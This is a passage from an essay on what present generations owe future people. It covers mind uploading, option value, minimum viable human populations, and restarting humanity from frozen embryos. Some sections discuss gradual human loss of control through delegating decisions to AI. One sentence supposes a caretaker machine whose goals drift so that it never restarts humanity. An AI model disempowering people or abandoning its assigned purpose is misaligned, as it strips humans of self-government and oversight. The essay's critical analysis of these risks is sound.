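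None of these texts would let a court order a government to keep humanity embodied. UNESCO's member states asked governments and others to promote respect for the declaration's ideals, mainly through education and information. States did not adopt the Maastricht text. PILA's *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) reports that 58 experts adopted its 36 principles, and Maastricht University counts more than 75 endorsements since. The drafters wanted both to clarify existing law and to develop it. If a principle restates a treaty, that treaty already binds the states that joined it, but anything further is a proposal. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) runs to about 250 pages.

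*Back to the Future?*, a legal analysis of the 2024 declaration, classes it as soft law and criticises it for referring to "needs and interests" instead of rights. The analysis also finds some precedent for that approach in the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 climate ruling against Switzerland, which relied on the duties of states and not on the rights of future generations. The UN General Assembly plans to review the declaration during its 83rd session, which should begin in 2028.

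UNESCO's declaration bears most directly on a simulated world. Future people who chose to organise their society digitally could cite Article 2. Their opponents could cite Article 3, on the form of human life, or Article 6, under which technology should not compromise the preservation of the human species. Together, the articles seem to let people choose almost anything about how they live except to stop being human. The drafters were probably thinking of genetic engineering, since Article 6 also protects the human genome.

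The Maastricht Principles come closer to a rule for acting under uncertainty. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, and that burden grows as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to remedy. A government that planned to move everyone into computers would face close to the heaviest possible burden.

### The value of waiting

The Maastricht rule has something in common with option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Let embodied life be worth 100. Digital life has a 0.85 chance of being worth 120 and is otherwise worth 0, perhaps because computers turn out to feel nothing. Converting everyone now has an expected value of

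(0.85 × 120) + (0.15 × 0) = 102.

This is more than 100, so people who had to decide today and cared only about expected value would convert. But if they could first find out whether digital life was any good, they would convert only if it was, and otherwise stay as they were. Waiting to learn then has a value of

(0.85 × 120) + (0.15 × 100) = 117.

If the research and delay reduce the value of waiting by 5, waiting is worth 112, which is 10 more than converting now. The advantage comes entirely from the 15 per cent of cases in which waiting avoids a disaster.

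The calculation assumes that conversion is irreversible. If people could return to their bodies without losing anything, they could convert immediately and go back if it failed. Someone would still have to notice the failure, which might be difficult if none of the converted people were conscious.

It also assumes that learning is possible, although researchers couldn't tell from uploaded minds' own reports whether they felt anything. If the best available test never raised a false alarm but detected a worthless digital life only half the time, waiting would be worth 102 + (0.15 × 0.5 × 100) − 5, or 104.5, which is still slightly better than converting now. If the test caught fewer than a third of failures, waiting would be worth less than converting now. Even then, the case for converting would be weak, because it is only 2 points better than staying embodied. If the chance of success were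 0.83 instead of 0.85, converting would be worth 99.6, and people would do better to keep their bodies.

A rights theorist would object to this calculation whatever the numbers, because later people's freedom counts in it only as a means to a better result. The present generation should then wait only if waiting has the higher expected value. With a 0.99 chance of success, converting now would be worth 118.8 and waiting 114.8, so by this calculation the present generation ought to convert everybody immediately. But a guardian who is 99 per cent sure that a girl would be happiest as a doctor may not bind her to medicine for life, because the decision belongs to the girl however good the odds are.

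Someone who favours the calculation can reply that every large policy closes some options for later people, and that a government that refused to weigh risks could never decide whether to build a railway. This is a good reason not to treat every option as a right. It is a weaker objection to rights that protect only a few important choices, which surely include whether to go on living as an embodied human being.

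### Who controls the computer

People in a simulation might have little say over their lives, even if those lives were very good. A simulated town could elect a council to set the school holidays, but the council couldn't stop the computer's owners from pausing the town, copying its residents or altering the councillors' opinions. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, though his life is easier than that of a slave with a cruel one. By that standard, the town's residents would be unfree even if the owners treated them well.

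The residents would be more secure if they owned the computer, kept copies of it in several countries and controlled the robots that repaired it. Embodied people also depend on others for water, food and electricity, but a water company can't rewrite its customers' beliefs, and customers who distrust it may be able to dig a well.

People with bodies can still lose the ability to govern themselves. In a Harvard lecture that he adapted for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, describes how this could happen without any machine rebelling. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives them a strong reason to delegate decisions to the AI. As more companies and public institutions do the same, people may live comfortably but no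 longer control where their society is heading. This could happen even if each decision to delegate was sensible and nobody wanted the result.

Ball rejects the belief that this is probably inevitable, which he calls the "silent consensus". He accepts that no single "we" controls the world today, but says that human beings together are still its main actors. He also denies that cleverer machines would have a better claim to that position, just as a citizen doesn't lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement.

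In November 2026 these questions became a public dispute. NDTV Profit describes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that executives at rival AI companies were opposing a view that many people at Anthropic reportedly hold, which is that people should let superintelligent machines make some decisions for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 25 November that he did not hold this view. He wrote that the argument against autocracy applies "word for word against governance by AI", because people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said his view of automation was mixed. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang of Meta had opposed a "handover" of society to AI.

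The executives agreed in public on the main question. Their motives are harder to judge, since they run competing companies and Amodei accused some of the others of commercial and political positioning. Their agreement also offers limited reassurance if Ball is right that people can lose control through a series of decisions without anyone intending it. Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but much of governing consists of tasks. A finance ministry might automate its forecasts, then its budget, then its draft laws, until the minister understood too little of the work to do anything except approve it.

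Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, is concerned more with who decides to delegate decisions to machines than with which decisions are delegated. It sees some sense in handing over matters in which machines serve people better, but objects to a few technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently. It asks whether any public would vote to build a technology meant to replace its own labour. It also discusses Iain Banks's Culture novels, which several AI executives have cited as an inspiration. In these novels, people enjoy abundance and great personal freedom while artificial Minds make the major decisions. Someone who cares only about how well lives go may find little wrong with that, but for someone who cares about self-government, the people of the Culture are in much the same position as the granddaughter in the resort, although the Minds are kinder than her grandfather.

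The ability to reverse a decision is a better test of people's freedom than having a body. A town that lets software time its traffic lights can switch the software off. If software also runs its hospital and waterworks, and the last engineers retired forty years ago, the town may have a legal right to switch it off but be unable to survive without it. A simulated society that owned and understood its hardware might govern itself better than that town.

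### Whether insisting on bodies also restricts choice

Someone could object that a duty to keep humanity embodied would itself restrict later people. Nobody chooses to be born with a body, and bodies bring illness and death. If people in 2300 would rather have begun life as software, their ancestors will have made the wrong choice for them.

Future people's ability to choose how to live is a strong objection to a permanent ban on digital minds. A government that sided with Ana and outlawed them for ever would close an option to all its successors, just as it would if it converted everyone. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers, 2018) lists "generational sovereignty" among the issues in the field. Thomas Jefferson took a radical view of it, proposing in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years so that each generation could govern itself. Laws on digital minds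 could come up for renewal in the same way.

The objection is weaker against a duty to keep embodied life possible. If uploading works, people with bodies can upload later, but people in a simulation may have no way of acquiring a body. The present generation has to start its children off in some form, and they will have more choices if they can later leave that form.

Waiting still permanently removes the digital option for anyone who dies in the meantime, such as a woman who dies in 2090 while researchers are investigating. If she could volunteer to upload, she would keep that option and might also help the researchers learn. If people ever learned to grow bodies for uploaded minds, and kept the Earth habitable, anyone could switch later, whether they started out embodied or uploaded.

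The case is harder if everyone alive in 2200 freely decides to upload and raise only digital children. Each may be entitled to do so, but together they remove the option of an embodied life for everyone who comes later. It would be unfair to force any of them to remain embodied, just as it would be unfair to make the last young woman on an emptying island stay to keep it inhabited. They might still owe their descendants something less demanding, such as leaving the land habitable and offering generous support to anyone willing to remain embodied. If nobody accepted that support, their descendants would have lost an important choice, though it would be hard to identify anyone who had wronged them.

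## What keeping embodied human life going would require

Suppose that in 2200 a few thousand people accept that support and stay in their bodies while everyone else uploads. Whether they keep embodied human life going depends on whether that means individual lives, the species or communities. Living people need others not to kill them or leave them to die. The species needs enough people to go on having children. Communities need adults who can raise those children and teach them a way of life.

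One of these can fail while the others hold. A war could kill five billion people without endangering the species. A last generation could live long, comfortable lives and have no children. Machines could breed and feed human beings who grew up without parents or a language.

### How many people the species needs

A minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a specified chance of surviving for a specified time. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) modelled 1,198 species and found a median of 1,377 individuals for a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* uses a stricter standard, a 99 per cent chance of lasting forty generations, and gives a median of 5,816 adults across 102 species. Traill and Brook (2007) converted published estimates for 212 species to a common standard and got a median of 4,169. Ecologists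 disagree about whether such medians are a good guide to any one species.

Small populations are vulnerable partly because relatives end up having offspring together. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains the 50/500 rule of thumb, under which a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding and 500 to keep the ability to adapt. The effective size is usually smaller than a head count because some animals never breed and others have many young. ConservationBytes' *We’re sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014) estimates that, on average, there is one effective individual for every five to ten counted, so an effective size of 500 requires a head count of 2,500 to 5,000.

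Most estimates of the smallest viable human population come from people planning voyages to other stars, since nobody can join a starship's crew halfway. The anthropologist John Moore's estimate appears in the University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002). Smith (2014) argued for a far larger crew in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*. Marin (2017) tested both proposals with a computer model in *HERITAGE*, and Marin and Beluffi (2018) revised the model in *Computing the minimal crew*. Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019) studied a real voyage in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, the landmass that once joined Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea.

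| Estimate | Founders | Period | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years | Numbers hold steady, and everyone has a chance to marry and have children |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | About 150 years | Good health despite at least one severe catastrophe |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | No simulated crew dies out |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300–1,550 | 100 generations, or about 2,800 years | No more than about a 10 per cent chance of falling below 50 people |

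The estimates differ partly in how much inbreeding they allow. Marin measures inbreeding by the chance that a child inherits two copies of a gene from the same ancestor. Each ancestor the parents share adds 1/2^(P+M+1) to that chance, where the ancestor is P generations back from the father and M from the mother. First cousins share two grandparents, each two generations back, so the chance for their child is 2 × 1/2⁵, or 6.25 per cent. Harm becomes noticeable when the chance reaches about 5 per cent. When Marin simulated 200 years with Moore's crew of 150, about 20 per cent of those who arrived were inbred to some degree. With 14,000 founders, fewer than 0.22 per cent were.

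Smith had also warned that one disaster could wipe out a crew of 150. Marin therefore simulated a plague that killed 30 per cent of each crew in the seventy-fifth year. Moore's crew survived it, but only about 56 people reached the destination. In a longer simulation, the crew died out after about 470 years.

The plague did less damage than the birth rule. Both crews aimed at two children per woman, but not every woman had two, so each generation was smaller than the last. Marin and Beluffi found that under this rule even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. They then tried a flexible rule, in which the program counted the crew each year, allowed an average of three children per woman while there was room, and stopped new pregnancies once the ship was 90 per cent full. With these checks and limits on inbreeding, 98 founders were enough for 6,300 years. But the ship had room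 for 500 people, so the crew could grow to about 450. Each result also came from only 100 simulated voyages, and even 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Bradshaw and colleagues assumed no such management. They used birth and death rates from hunter-gatherer societies, with 4.69 births per woman and growth of about 0.37 per cent a year. At that rate a population takes nearly two centuries to double, so it stays small enough that a run of bad luck could end it. Their result depended mostly on death rates and fertility, and hardly at all on how many people the land could feed. Ten groups of about 130 people, arriving some 70 years apart, would have done about as well as 1,300 people arriving at once.

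Torres gives the range of estimates as 150 to 40,000 people. Much of the spread comes from the difference between surviving and surviving comfortably. Smith has also named 10,000 as a minimum, according to Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), but in Wall's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* (2014) he asks, "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" A plan for the species should probably include thousands of people, because the figures near 100 depend on a model in which everyone obeys a strict birth policy for centuries.

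### Why the minimum is not enough

Smith's safe figure of 40,000 is one in every 200,000 people alive today. If everyone else died in a preventable disaster, the species would still be viable, but nearly every duty to preserve a living person's life would have gone unfulfilled, however many children the survivors had.

Most communities would disappear too. People speak about 7,000 languages, so a group of 40,000 that represented them equally would have fewer than six speakers of each. Tuvalu's 11,000 people would fill more than a quarter of the places. Planners could keep a few communities whole or take a handful of people from each, too few to run a school or choose a council.

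The survivors' descendants would also have less freedom than people have now. Marin and Beluffi let couples have children only between their early thirties and forty, and their program pairs people at random. Random pairing is a simplification, but a real group of a hundred would have to police who had children with whom. Moore wanted everyone to have at least ten possible spouses within three years of their own age, a generous number for a starship but a small one by the standards of a town. He also admitted that planners on Earth could do little to prevent a crew from setting up lifetime slavery.

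A population can also fall this low without a disaster. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to about 40,000 in thirty generations, or roughly nine hundred years. Later generations would have centuries to reverse the decline, provided they could still feed and raise larger families.

### Food, water, climate and disease

Human bodies need the narrow range of conditions that Critch and Krueger list, such as breathable air, liquid water and digestible food. Most known dangers would take these away from only some people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, largely because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Another research team expects less soot and a milder effect. Even under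 the higher estimate, nearly three billion people could survive, about 70,000 times the population Smith considers safe, so a government that cared only about the survival of the species could almost ignore such a war.

Keeping embodied people alive would also require disease control. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. The same death rate today would leave 800 million people worldwide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could wipe out humanity by itself. A severe one could still interrupt food, water and power supplies and so kill people it never infected. The risk from engineered organisms is harder to judge. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life.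 Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which would threaten the food supply as well.

Climate change is already making droughts, floods and famines worse. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4°C. Some researchers think this warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, while others reply that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases. The dispute makes little difference to what others owe a family whose well has dried up.

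Settlers on Mars would have to manufacture even the air they breathe. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimates that it would take at least 110 settlers to do all the work needed for survival in the time available. He divides the time each task would take one person living alone by n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α reflects how easily they can share the task. A hundred people can share one water plant, for instance, so each has less to do. After deducting sleep, meals, rest and the time of people too young or old to work, he estimates that 31.25 per cent of the settlers' total time is available for work, an average of 7.5 hours a day per person, babies included.

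Salotti calls this a rough estimate, and it is most useful for showing what the work consists of. A lone settler would spend nearly all their time on industrial tasks, but among 110 settlers half the work would be social, including raising babies, health care and cultural events.

### Children, language and skills

Babies need more than food and warmth. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in orphanages to stay there or move to foster families. The orphanages fed and washed the children, but the staff who looked after them worked in shifts. The children who moved did better on later intelligence tests, and those who moved before the age of two generally did best.

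Children also need other people to acquire a language, though not necessarily an existing one. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils who had no common language began to sign to one another, and younger pupils developed those gestures into a full language. So children who inherited no language might create one, but it would take a generation or more, and someone would have to look after them in the meantime. They also wouldn't be able to read anything their ancestors had left.

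Practical skills can disappear while a population survives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in the far north-west of Greenland. The survivors stopped making kayaks and bows and arrows, apparently because nobody left knew how, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived about forty years later and taught them again. A technological society needs far more specialists than a hunting camp, which Smith gives as a further reason to send large numbers of people to Mars. *Mars Colonization* puts the minimum for a lasting colony at 5,000.

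### Restarting humanity from a freezer

Someone might store frozen embryos, genomes and records, and leave machines to start humanity again after a catastrophe, instead of keeping people alive through it. Storage is the easiest part. In 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo that had been frozen for more than thirty years. Marin notes that such material could in principle last indefinitely, though some of it might fail over time. A genome stored as data would be much harder to use, because somebody would have to build the DNA and put it into a living egg cell.

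The embryos would then need wombs. Marin cites promising experiments in which an artificial womb supported very premature lambs, but those lambs had already spent most of a normal pregnancy inside a ewe. Nobody has grown a human embryo to term outside a woman's body. The newborns would also need microbes. Babies normally pick up gut bacteria from their mothers and other people, and mice raised without them develop poor immune systems. The freezer would have to hold living bacteria as well as embryos, and the machines would have to give the newborns those bacteria safely.

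Someone would then have to raise the children. If the machines aimed for the 1,300 founders that Bradshaw and colleagues recommend and started fifty babies a year, they would need twenty-six years. Machines would do all the parenting for the first eighteen years or so, after which the eldest children could help with the youngest. The Bucharest study suggests that children need more than competent feeding. Perhaps a robot could give a child steady, responsive care, but nobody has tested that from birth, and it would be hard to justify an experiment on children who had no human to take over if it failed.

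The children would need a habitable place with soil, clean water and seed that still grew. A disaster bad enough to kill everyone might leave no such place for a very long time. Some reliable agent would also have to maintain itself and the freezer without supplies for perhaps a thousand years, then judge when the Earth was safe. If it began too early, the children would die. If its goals had drifted, or it preferred a world of machines, it might never begin.

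If gestation, care, microbes, habitat and the machine in charge each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of success. Ninety per cent is generous for technologies that mostly don't exist. A second freezer would not help much if embryos from both had to be gestated in the same faulty artificial womb.

### A thousand years with nobody

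Suppose the restart works, and healthy children grow up on a green Earth a thousand years after the last embodied human died. On the total view, little has gone wrong, because a thousand years is a short gap in a long future. For other obligations, it matters how the gap began. If people died in a disaster that others could have prevented, the people who could have prevented it failed them, and births a thousand years later can't repair that. Anyone who destroyed a community would still have wronged its members. The new children might learn the community's language from recordings, but no living member could teach them or accept them into the community.

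If everyone had freely chosen not to have children, the last generation might not have been wronged by anyone. But its members might still have failed the children frozen as embryos. Like Piet, who fell ill from the nuclear waste, those children might have a complaint about the policy that harmed them even if they owe their existence to it. Their complaint would be that they had a right to human care, which the last generation could have provided by thawing some of the embryos and raising the children themselves.

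Stored embryos are much more useful when there are living people to raise the children. Marin points out that even a tiny crew could carry enough frozen sperm, eggs or embryos to prevent inbreeding, without needing artificial wombs or leaving children without parents. Smith accepts that a few human "tenders" could do this, but sets the idea aside because it is so unlike life in a community. On Earth, a few hundred survivors would have a better chance of recovering their numbers if they had frozen sperm, eggs or embryos, but very few adults would still need to teach a great many children.

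### Forty thousand people in a valley

A planner who doesn't trust the freezer might keep a small population alive instead. Suppose machines look after 40,000 people, the number Smith considers safe, in a fertile valley and archive or upload everyone else. The species survives, and the valley's residents have excellent medical care.

The people whom the machines archive are dead, and the machines have wronged anyone they upload without consent, even if that person survives. Keeping 40,000 others alive does not make up for those deaths or for uploading people without their consent.

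The planner may also have wronged the residents. Someone chose them, perhaps for their genes, and may have separated them from relatives who were not chosen. Their children may inherit a pleasant valley that they can't leave, with a limit on births and machines that nobody there knows how to repair, so they would hardly govern themselves. They would also be more vulnerable than one would expect from their number, because a single fire or machine fault could harm all of them. Several settlements that could exchange people and seed would be safer.

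Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, has proposed a refuge for people that sounds similar. According to Live Science, he compares it with the Global Seed Vault in Svalbard, Norway, which stores duplicates of the world's seeds inside a mountain. The vault is valuable because farmers keep growing crops outside it. A refuge staffed by volunteers for a year at a time, while everyone else lived normally, would likewise add protection without taking anyone's life or home, whereas the valley replaces what it was supposed to back up.

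The valley would be easier to justify if everyone else had uploaded by choice and its residents had chosen to stay, because the machines would then be supporting people who wanted an embodied life. To avoid living in something like a nature reserve, the residents would need land to expand into, control over the machines, and enough skill to manage if the machines stopped. With those, 40,000 people could sustain several communities.

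### What stored information can do for living people

During the war in Syria, researchers lost access to an important seed collection near Aleppo. They withdrew duplicates from the Svalbard seed vault, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back. A seed collection's digital catalogue records where each variety came from and how it copes with drought or disease. A plant breeder who also has genetic data can find a useful trait in months instead of years. But people can't grow crops from a catalogue or a DNA sequence, so they have to keep planting the seed.

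Medical and family records would be especially useful to a small population. Iceland has a genealogical database that covers most of the people who have ever lived there, and in 2013 programmers made an app that let two people check how closely they were related before becoming involved. An isolated settlement could use such records to avoid harmful inbreeding while still letting people choose their own partners. Its doctors could also look up which treatments had worked for a patient's relatives.

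Warning systems protect living people more directly. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one that size will hit the Earth in the next century. But warnings help only people who can act on them. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 a storm at least as strong killed a few thousand. Forecasters had issued warnings, volunteers had carried them from village to village, and many people had gone to concrete shelters.

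Survivors of a disaster may also have lost their institutions and much of their society's knowledge. *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* suggests that libraries, schools and stores of knowledge built to withstand a catastrophe could help. The form of storage matters because a drive full of engineering manuals is useless to people without electricity. A printed guide to purifying water and delivering babies might save more lives in the first year, and the drive would become valuable once someone repaired a generator. Drawings of a kayak might have helped the Greenland Inuit too, though they would have needed practice before they could build one they trusted at sea.
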